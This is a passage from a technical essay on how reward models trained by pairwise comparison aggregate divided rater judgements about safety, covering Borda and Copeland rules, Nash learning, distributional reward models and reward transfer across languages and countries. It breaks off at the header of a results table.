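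This limits the argument but doesn't refute it, since step 2 claims only that some prompts are contingent. It does show that developers need to know how many prompts are affected, and the studies don't provide that figure. The studies also don't test step 2 exactly as stated, because none of them asked people to rank two responses to the same prompt. DICES raters labelled single replies, D3CODE participants rated comments from social media, and PluriHarms participants rated requests. Communities that give a response different safety labels may still rank a pair of responses in the same order, since they may differ only in their thresholds. Researchers have collected ratings in the United States and Germany and fine-tuned models on them, but for most pairs of countries the evidence for reversals is indirect. Still, it would be surprising if there were none, given how much people disagree about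 alcohol, religion and sex.

One objection to Step 3 is that the prompt may reveal the community. If the parent writes in Danish, or mentions a mosque or a price in rupees, a reward model could in principle learn to score the same advice differently. Many SafeWorld questions name a country or region. About a quarter deliberately name none, and for those Yin and colleagues expect an answer that covers the main places where the situation might cause trouble. Such an answer resembles response (b) in the wine example, which says that law and custom vary. If every community accepts it, a developer can avoid some conflicts by rewarding it.

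But these clues help only if the labels on such prompts come from the community in question. When American contractors label all the Danish prompts, the reward model learns what Americans think of Danish families. Many communities can also share a language, and the studies above found more disagreement within countries than between them, so even a stated country leaves much uncertain about the user's views. Nothing in the lynching conversation reveals whether the user is Black or White. Some raters will object that the answer that covers every case treats the matter as unsettled.

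Finally, a developer may deliberately adopt one standard, in which case the right order no longer depends on the community. Even if most people in some place see no harm in insulting a minority, a developer need not train a model to agree with them. Davani and colleagues caution that a group's tendency to find more or less content offensive does not necessarily mean that moderation policies should differ for it. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on a policy, and treat its design as outside the scope of their work.

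This objection is valid in that one set of scores can be right by one standard. But it changes the aim from respecting the judgements of the whole target population to applying a rule that some of its members reject. The developer also still needs people or models to apply the rule. In D3CODE, most of the regional difference remained even with a shared definition, so two rater pools using the same written standard could still produce different labels unless the developer screens out raters who disagree, as the BeaverTails team did.

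## What a single score does when raters disagree

When communities rank the same responses differently, a reward model that gives each response one score still puts the responses in a single order. The pairwise loss determines that order by a definite rule, which mathematicians studied as a voting method long before anyone trained a language model. This rule lets us work out which raters' preferences prevail, and how the order changes when a developer cleans the labels or leaves out a response.

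### Divided raters and unsure raters

Suppose two communities compare responses *a* and *b*. Everyone in the larger community, which has 60% of the raters, is certain that *a* is safer, and everyone in the smaller one is certain that *b* is. In a second population, every rater is unsure and would pick *a* six times out of ten. If each rater labels the pair once, a randomly chosen label favours *a* with probability 0.6 in both populations. The best score gap is therefore 0.405 in both, and no training method could distinguish the populations using these labels.

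The two situations are very different for users, though. Unsure raters would probably accept either response, but in the divided population any choice goes against the firm judgement of at least 40% of people.

Asking each rater a second time would help. If people forgot their first answer, the certain raters would repeat it every time and the unsure ones only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). People do remember, so a developer would ask about a different but related pair. Halpern and colleagues describe theoretical results in which two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of opinions in a population, under some assumptions about how preferences depend on features of the responses. Asking for the best of three responses can also be enough, and the time a rater takes to decide may indicate how strongly they feel. To use paired answers, the developer must know which labels came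 from the same person.

### The Borda theorem

Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed an election method that rewards candidates for every rival they beat on every ballot. For a reward model, the Borda score of a response is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

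Here *Q* is the distribution of responses that raters compare for one prompt, and *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) is the share of raters who prefer *y* to *z*. A response compared with itself counts as a tie, so *P*(*y* ≻ *y*) = 1/2.

The theorem concerns an ideal case in which the developer knows all these shares and can give each response any score. If the scores *r\** minimise the average pairwise loss and are finite, then

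$$r^{*}(y)>r^{*}(y')\quad\text{exactly when}\quad B(y)>B(y')$$

The proof is short. Differentiating the average loss with respect to the score of one response *y* gives

$$Q(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\sigma\big(r^{*}(y)-r^{*}(z)\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side depends on the response only through *r\**(*y*), and it always increases with *r\**(*y*) because σ is an increasing function. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

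In other words, training matches each response's average win rate. It need not match the vote on any particular pair.

The central equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the theorem to hidden context, its term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples are the rater's community, a passing mood and, if a developer mixes rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the criterion the rater used. The theorem covers all of these because the loss depends only on the share of votes, not on the reasons behind them.

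### Three responses to the wine question

In the wine example, response (a) allows the 16-year-old a small glass with dinner, (b) explains that law and custom vary, and (c) refuses to help. Suppose 60% of raters rank them *a*, *b*, *c* from safest to least safe, and the other 40% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Each row of the table gives the share of raters who prefer that response to each of the other two. A response's Borda score is the average of its two shares.

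| Response | Preferred to (a) | Preferred to (b) | Preferred to (c) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Small glass | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| (b) Law and custom vary | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| (c) Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Response (b) gets the highest score because every rater prefers it to the refusal, (c), even though 60% of raters prefer (a) to each alternative. If we fit a free score for each response to these shares and set (a) at 0, (b) gets about 0.31 and (c) about −1.24. These scores imply that 58% of raters prefer (b) to (a), but only 40% do. If the starting model gives the three responses equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy answers with (b) about 95% of the time.

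Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that training on majority labels follows a different voting method, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Here (a) wins both of its contests, (b) wins one and (c) none, so keeping only the majority labels changes the winner to (a), even though the raters' preferences are the same.

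Dropping the refusal also makes (a) the winner. With only two responses left, the Borda scores are 0.6 for (a) and 0.4 for (b).

This can happen even if raters still see some refusals. If refusals make up a share *q* of the responses that raters compare, the Borda score of (b) exceeds that of (a) by 0.5*q* − 0.1, so (b) wins only when more than a fifth of the responses are refusals. That share depends largely on which language model wrote the responses, so switching from a cautious model that often refuses to a more permissive one can change the winner from (b) to (a).

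Paraphrases cause the same problem, since ten versions of one refusal count as ten responses. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and others that adding near-copies can substantially change the scores in standard training. The proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. In theory, this works for a given measure of similarity, but someone has to choose that measure and so decide, for instance, whether a curt refusal and a sympathetic one are the same answer.

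### Compromise and blandness

Many people would be content to see (b) win. It is the first choice of one community and the second choice of the other, whereas 40% of raters consider (a) the least safe of the three. Borda's method tends to favour such widely acceptable answers over polarising ones, which is the usual argument for it. This argument has some force for safety, because an answer that a large community finds harmful may do more damage than one that is only less useful.

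But this protection for minorities is limited. If a share *p* of raters hold the majority view in this example, the Borda score of (a) is *p* and that of (b) is 1 − *p*/2, so the compromise wins only while *p* is below two thirds. With a majority of 70%, the policy learns to favour the small glass, and the other 30% get the answer they ranked last. A developer whose raters nearly all come from one community can't count on Borda's method to favour a compromise with people outside it.

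Critics also complain that the method favours bland answers, because a response that everybody finds tolerable can beat one that many people think excellent and others dislike. Response (b) is open to this criticism. It tells the parent to check the law and then decide, which is roughly what the parent was asking for help with. A vague answer about one glass of wine probably does little harm, but someone asking whether two medicines are safe together needs a definite reply.

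Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda's method can also reward raters for misreporting their views. Raters who want (a) to win could claim that the refusal is safer than (b), ranking the responses (a), (c), (b). If more than a third of the majority did this, the Borda score of (b) would fall below 0.6 and (a) would win. Paid raters who label isolated pairs have little reason to try this and would struggle to coordinate. The concern is more serious when a developer trains on feedback from the public, who may care a lot about the result.

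### Strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the service for the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

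Suppose 80% of the students are rich and each loses 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while each poorer student gains 20. Showing it benefits students by 3.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels are against it. The labels would be the same if each poorer student gained only 1 unit, but showing the information would then do more harm than good.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, no training method can always rank responses by their average utility, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. They also show that ordinary training does get the order right when each rater's utility for a response varies around the average in the same way for every response, and independently between responses. Small lapses of attention might meet this condition, but cultural disagreement generally won't, since communities may disagree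 much more about the small glass of wine than about the refusal.

Asking for numerical ratings avoids the problem in principle. A model that minimises the squared error of its predictions learns the average rating, so strong feelings count for more. But averaging assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, and it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous, and they see it as an advantage in some settings that Borda's method mutes extreme preferences.

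### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three communities of equal size rank three responses, from best to worst, as *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. Two thirds of raters prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two thirds prefer *c* to *a*. All three Borda scores are 0.5, so ordinary training gives the responses equal scores, and a developer looking at those scores would think the raters were indifferent.

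Nash learning from human feedback does away with the single score. It trains a model to predict which of two responses a rater would prefer, then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

*P*(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′. In practice the policy improves by competing against versions of itself, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, the solution for the three communities gives each response a third of the time.

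Results by Gölz and others, which Halpern and colleagues report, give a more general argument for Nash learning. They concern the worst-case loss of average utility, measured as the best achievable average divided by the trained policy's average. The results assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a factor η for how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, the worst-case ratio is at least about η for ordinary reward learning and at most about η/2 for Nash learning. No method can guarantee a lower worst-case ratio than Nash learning if each rater contributes a single comparison.

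Nash learning does little for a minority when there is no cycle. In the wine example, 60% of raters prefer (a) to either alternative, so a policy without the penalty would always give (a). Removing the refusal from the options would not change this, so the result is more stable than Borda's, but it is also less of a compromise.

### Unanimous preferences that the model reverses

If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher Borda score, and a model that can assign each response any score will rank it higher. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so this guarantee can fail.

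A deliberately crude model shows how. It scores each response by multiplying one feature, how firmly the response takes a side, by a learned weight. The feature is 5 for the small glass (a), 0 for the answer that law and custom vary (b), and 1 for the refusal (c). A positive weight ranks the responses *a*, *c*, *b*, and a negative weight ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. With the votes from the table, the loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.04, so the refusal scores slightly higher than (b), although every rater prefers (b). The comparisons involving (a) affect the weight more than the unanimous comparison does because their differences in the feature are larger, 5 and 4 against 1.

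Adding a second feature would fix this small example. But Ge and others proved that for a broad family of losses, including the pairwise ranking loss, there are always some features and raters for which a linear reward reverses a unanimous preference. A reward model's reward is linear if the developer trains only its last layer, the scalar head. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to certain polynomial rewards. These theorems don't show that such failures are common. Most developers also train the earlier layers, which makes the model more flexible.

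Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, tried to reduce such reversals. They added a separate correction to each response's linear score and looked for the smallest total correction that satisfies all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. New responses have no corrections, so a second version of the method also penalises the linear part for every pair it fails to rank correctly by a set margin.

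They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing a contested question. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. For each trial the researchers sampled 500 groups and turned each statement into 768 numerical features:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
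| Linear Bradley-Terry model | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Corrections with a penalty on the linear part | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The first row suggests that unanimity failures occur with real preferences, at least for linear models and groups of five. The improvement is large, but the percentages measure how well each model reproduces the rankings it was fitted to. With 768 weights and only 2,000 statements, a close fit is weak evidence about how the model would rank new statements. Respecting more majority preferences is also a particular choice of voting rule. In the wine example, that rule would favour (a), which 40% of raters rank last.

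### Disagreement in real preference data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how often raters disagree and whether reward models detect this disagreement. They obtained the individual labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose public versions contained only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

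Most of these disagreements were about matters other than safety. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and found that length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Vague prompts and formatting were also common causes. Outright errors, such as false statements that some raters missed, contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the MultiPref sample, 20% of the pairs contained two different refusals, and 16% involved a safety concern, such as whether to describe acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. The HelpSteer2 sample contained neither. The study shows that disagreement is often more than carelessness, but it doesn't measure differences between cultures.

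Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, a small and now outdated Meta model, using either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label separately. In theory, training on every label should shrink the score gaps for divided pairs, but it shrank them for all kinds of pairs. In MultiPref, the average probability that the model gave to the higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most raters called a tie. On divided pairs, the models still predicted a winner about as decisively as on pairs where raters agreed.

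The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify a divided pair. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Chance is 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger reward models from 2024 scored 0.49 and 0.40. The size of the gap did not help find disagreement and was sometimes slightly misleading.

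This doesn't contradict the Borda theorem, which assumes that the developer can set every score freely. A network can give smaller score gaps to pairs that divide raters only if it can recognise those pairs from the text. Most of the pairs were about ordinary requests. Disagreements about safety might be easier to recognise because they tend to concern a limited set of subjects.

Language models acting as judges gave similar results. In MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. When raters disagreed about whether a model should answer or refuse, the judge preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model designed to refuse whenever any community would consider the answer unsafe will therefore score poorly with such a judge.

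### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a range of possible scores for each response, to allow for hidden context. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and training minimises

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^{2}+s_b^{2}}}\right)$$

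for each pair in which the rater preferred *a* to *b*. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn for *a* exceeds one drawn for *b*. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data, with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was either twice its number or zero, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. Average utility therefore equalled the number across the whole range. But an alternative at 0.9 won only about half of its comparisons, while one at 0.7 won about 80%. The ordinary model learned scores close to the Borda scores, as the theorem predicts, so it ranked alternatives above 0.8 lower than their average utility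 warranted. The distributional model correctly gave these alternatives a wide spread of scores.

The researchers then turned to HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the criterion is a hidden context. They collected responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

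| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, judged by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, judged cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values, judged by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
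| Evenly spaced values, judged cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

"Judged cautiously" means ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores, near the low end of the model's predictions. In one pair, the user asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful response has a higher mean score than the refusal because it is more helpful, but its scores are also more spread out, so its 1st percentile is lower.

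The improvement comes from the cautious ranking, since both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when judged by their mean scores. A reward model trained only on harmlessness still made far fewer mistakes on jailbreaks. If developers have recorded the criterion for each pair, two separate models are probably better. Distributional learning is more attractive when nobody recorded the hidden context, and a rater's community usually isn't recorded.

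Predicting a spread doesn't settle whether raters are divided or unsure. A 60% vote fits a difference in means of about 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. The model can estimate the spread only by comparing many pairs, and raters' random errors widen the estimate just as real disagreement does. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the estimates are accurate.

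Cautious ranking also comes close to giving the strictest raters a veto. Suppose the model predicts a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 for *a*, the small glass of wine; 0.8 and 0.5 for *b*, the answer that law and custom vary; and −0.5 and 0.3 for *c*, the refusal. Ranking by the mean gives *a*, *b*, *c*, the majority's order. The 1st percentiles are about −3.7, −0.4 and −1.2, so ranking by them gives *b*, *c*, *a*, the order of the 40% minority. A developer may want this for questions about weapons, but applied to every subject it would favour refusing whatever some group of raters dislikes.

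Zhang and colleagues tested the mean-and-spread loss on their own data and found that it detected divided pairs slightly better than chance but was much worse at predicting preferences. Their revised version trains on every label, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, and accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar responses similarly. They also tried a classifier that predicts how raters would distribute their ratings from 1 to 5, but only on HelpSteer2, the only one of their datasets with such ratings.

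| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, revised | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The revised method predicts preferences about as well as a Bradley-Terry model and gives some warning of disagreement, but the warning is unreliable. Even at the best AUROC, 0.648, when raters split on one pair of responses and agreed on another, the method scores the wrong pair as more divisive about a third of the time. A wide spread also doesn't show who objects to a response, so a developer who wanted to give each community the answer it considers safe would need labels that record where the raters came from.

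## Transfer to other languages and to other populations

Few developers have labels from every community that will use their product. More often they train a reward model on one rater pool's labels, mostly in English, and hope that it will still work when the prompt and responses are in another language, and that its rankings will match another population's judgements. Researchers often treat these two claims as one.

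Suppose American raters rank a refusal above a response that allows a small glass of wine, and a reward model learns the same ranking. Someone then translates the parent's question and both responses into Danish. If the reward model still scores the refusal higher, the ranking has transferred to Danish. Danish parents may well disagree with it, but the test can't show this because it doesn't include their judgments. People who use the same language can also disagree, for example when raters in Lagos and London read the same response in English.

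In many multilingual tests of reward models, as in the Danish example, researchers machine-translate an English test set and keep the original labels. A high score means the reward model can apply the original raters' standard to text in the new language, but the test doesn't measure whether speakers of that language share the standard.

### Reward models in a second language

Early results on transfer between languages were encouraging. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model in one language and used it to improve a language model that wrote in another. They tested this on summaries in six languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, and on open-ended conversation in English, Spanish and Russian. The models were small and are now obsolete. The transferred reward model generally helped, both in best-of-N selection and in reinforcement learning.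 For some language pairs, native or advanced speakers judged the results, and in the best cases they preferred the improved output to the original model's more than 70% of the time.

Sometimes a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because each reward model learns to overrate certain words. A policy that writes in Spanish can exploit the words that a Spanish reward model overrates, but it rarely uses the English words that an English one overrates. Their evidence for this is weak, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variance in scores when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another.

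This study used human ratings collected in each language, so it offers a little evidence about whether populations agree. But German and Turkish readers have few reasons to disagree about what makes a good summary. The researchers assume that a good English answer is still good in Spanish, and acknowledge in a footnote that people may judge culture-specific cases differently.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, included safety. They assembled 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a separate reward model on each version and tested it on a translation of RewardBench, a standard English test for reward models. These are the results for the safety pairs, using two base models with 3 billion parameters:

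| Test language | Llama, trained on translations | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on translations | Qwen, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Italian | 88.5% | 88.7% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Korean | 80.9% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| Chinese | 81.2% | 82.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |

Training on English gave better results in every case. Hong and colleagues argue that English training disturbs a multilingual model's internal representations less than training in other languages does. Translation errors may also have contributed, because the English reward models learned from original text and the others from machine translations. A fairer comparison would use preference data written and labelled by people in Korean or Chinese.

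One of the five English datasets was the Safe RLHF data, whose raters were probably in China, so a dataset's language can be a poor guide to whose judgements it contains. If a developer trains on those pairs in English and tests in Chinese, the language changes, but the training judgements may already be those of people in China.

### Losses outside English

In the same experiments, the English-trained Llama model scored 54.7% on ordinary chat pairs in Chinese, barely above chance and 14 points below the model trained on translations. Hong and colleagues also tested two existing reward models and two language models acting as judges. These four models averaged 87–90% across all categories in English, 79–83% in Spanish and Italian, 72–76% in Korean and 70–74% in Chinese.

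Hong and colleagues call this strong transfer. But a random choice would be right half the time, so a reward model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% has lost half of its advantage over guessing. Some reward models also failed severely on the multilingual safety pairs that Son and colleagues built, in which every preferred response was a refusal.

A later study, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), found that training in English did worse than training in the target language. Wu and Choudhury took questions and answers from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations, translated them into Korean, Thai and Chinese, and trained reward models based on Gemma-2b, a small Google model. Averaged over the three forums and three languages, reward models trained on English were right 62% of the time, and those trained on the translations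 were right 66% of the time. Reward models trained and tested on the original English posts averaged about 73%.

Wu and Choudhury closed the gap without labels in the new language. Their method, DIAL, gives the network two output layers. One learns from the labelled English pairs to score responses. The other, called the critic, measures how far apart the network's representations of English and foreign-language text are, and training brings them closer together. The reward model then has to rely on features that the two languages share. It reached 66%, the same as a model trained on labelled translations.

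Their theoretical argument shows clearly why success across languages need not carry over to populations. Let *f* be the true reward function, which decides the right order for every pair, and let ε measure how often, roughly, the reward model *r* disagrees with it. The theorem limits the error in the target language, *T*, in terms of the error in the source language, *S*:

$$\varepsilon_T(r,f)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(r,f)+\frac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

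*W*<sub>1</sub> is the distance between the two kinds of text, and *K* limits how quickly the score can change from one text to another. The critic reduces *W*<sub>1</sub>, and the labelled English pairs reduce the source error. But the theorem uses the same *f* on both sides, so it assumes that both languages have the same right answers.

If two populations have different standards, *f<sub>S</sub>* and *f<sub>T</sub>*, the limit needs another term. Reversing the right order of a pair can raise its error by at most 1, so

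$$\varepsilon_T(r,f_T)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(r,f_S)+\frac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)+d$$

where *d* is the share of the target pairs that the two standards order differently. Better translation and better training can shrink the first two terms, but they leave *d* as it is. DIAL could even make matters worse, because it removes the differences by which a reward model might tell that a question comes from another community. That is an advantage when the right ranking is the same everywhere and a handicap when it isn't.

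### Global and local harms in the Aya study

Translating English prompts also misses dangerous questions that English speakers would not think to ask. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, therefore paid native speakers to write harmful prompts in eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino. The resulting Aya red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts, roughly 900 per language.

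The writers marked each prompt as a global or a local harm. People everywhere recognise a global harm, such as a request for a method of suicide, as harmful. Recognising a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not receive an education, and a reader needs to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the education system has left out. About a third of the prompts are local, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. This range may reflect differences in how the writers understood "local" as much as differences in the harms themselves.

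The researchers used 100 prompts per language to produce training data. A language model rephrased them to make more, two models answered each one, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The researchers then trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that is now outdated, in six of the languages. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred answers and then applied DPO, with safety examples making up 15% of the data. GPT-4 judged whether the trained models' answers were harmful:

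| Safety examples used in training | Harmful answers to global prompts | Reduction | Harmful answers to local prompts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 12.2% | 66.2% | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Local only | 8.0% | 77.8% | 7.6% | 71.1% |
| Both | 12.9% | 64.3% | 10.6% | 59.7% |

The reductions are relative to the model before this training. Local examples reduced global harms more than global examples did, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps local prompts are more varied or harder, so training on them teaches the model something more general. That would not explain why adding global examples to local ones made the results worse. With supervised fine-tuning alone, local examples still did best on global harms, but by less than 2 percentage points.

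GPT-4 may also have missed many harmful answers. Native speakers judged a sample of the answers from the model trained on both kinds of prompt and labeled 30.5% harmful, while GPT-4 labeled 14.4% harmful. They also found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did in the original model's answers, so training reduced harm by both measures. But Aakanksha and colleagues do not report a human check of the model trained only on local harms, which produced the surprising result.

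If the result holds, developers could improve safety everywhere by collecting examples from particular places. But the result has little bearing on judgements that people still dispute once they know the facts. Most outsiders would probably see the harm in the Badjao question after a short explanation. No two populations in the study judged the same answers, and all the preference labels came from GPT-4. Even the "global" label records only what a writer in one language believed people elsewhere would think.

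### Americans and Germans judging the same responses

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States and Germany to rate the same material. They recruited 1,095 participants, about half in each country, through the online platform Prolific. Each person read five prompts with their responses and rated every response for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes instructed to answer as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality. Participants in Germany read German translations.

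The difference between the two countries was not statistically significant on any of the five scales. Differences within the countries were clearer:

| Comparison | Scale | Change in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | Toxicity | −18% |
| Men against women | Stereotypical bias | −21% |
| Conservatives against liberals | Sensitivity | +28% |
| Conservatives against liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% |
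| Black against White participants | Sensitivity | +58% |
| Black against White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% |
| Ages 51–60 against 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% |
| Germany against the United States | Toxicity | −7%, not significant |

These are changes in odds, which look larger than the same effects expressed as percentages of people. If half of the women called a response toxic and the men's odds of doing so were 18% lower, about 45% of the men would have called it toxic.

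Americans and Germans may still disagree, even though the analysis found no significant difference between the countries. Judging from the published estimate and its p-value, the odds of a higher toxicity rating could be anywhere from about 20% lower to 7% higher in Germany than in the United States, so the true difference might be as large as the one between men and women. Like the published D3CODE breakdown, the analysis compares only overall strictness, so it can't show whether the two countries object to different responses.

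Ali and colleagues next used DPO to train seven base models on the ratings of one group at a time, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants. They did not compare Americans with Germans this way. GPT-4o-mini then scored the outputs. Models trained on women's ratings were 3 to 4 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was about 5 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and about 5 points higher in models trained on White participants' ratings than in those trained on Black participants'.

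The choice of raters slightly changed the models' behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings, because OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by a single standard. Conservatives and Black participants had found more emotional awareness in the original responses, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. This may be because GPT-4o-mini's scoring was closer to the other groups' idea of emotional awareness.

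Agreement within the groups was also modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants for toxicity. A model tuned to "conservative" ratings therefore averages over much disagreement among conservatives.

How the researchers handled that disagreement affected the results more than the choice of group did. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the scorer's scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for only the responses on which all raters agreed. The last figure may be so low because raters agreed fully on only about 15% of responses, which left little to train on. A shortage of data doesn't explain the poor result for majority votes as easily, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response and reduced toxicity by 0.229.

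### Steering a reward model towards one country

A developer with a general reward model and a few labels from another country can fine-tune the model on those labels. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve on this method. The data came from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from many countries talked with language models and scored the responses. The researchers turned the scores into ranked pairs for seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they treated as representing majority opinion.

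The method, SCPO, has two steps before training. In the filtering step, the general reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the gap between the scores gives the probability that the model would make the same choice as the participant. SCPO keeps a pair only if this probability is below a threshold, τ. With τ at 0.5, only the pairs on which the participant and the general model disagree remain. The tuned version sets τ to 0.7, so some pairs with weak agreement also remain.

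In the weighting step, each remaining pair receives the weight

$$W=\min\left(e^{(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-))/\beta},\,1\right)$$

where *r* is the general model's score, *y*<sub>+</sub> the response the participant preferred and *y*<sub>−</sub> the other one. Here β controls how fast the weight falls as disagreement grows. Fine-tuning then uses the ordinary pairwise loss, multiplied by the weight. In one pair, a Canadian asked whether Nietzsche was wrong and preferred the response that declined to judge. The general model scored that response −0.89 and the other one 0.51. With β at 1, the pair has a weight of 0.25, so it counts for a quarter as much as a pair on which the two agree.

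Oh and colleagues tested the method on held-out participants from each country. The table gives averages over the seven countries for two general reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Tülu 3. The middle column covers only the pairs on which the country's participants contradict the small general model:

| Training | Small model, all pairs | Small model, contradicting pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
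|---|---|---|---|
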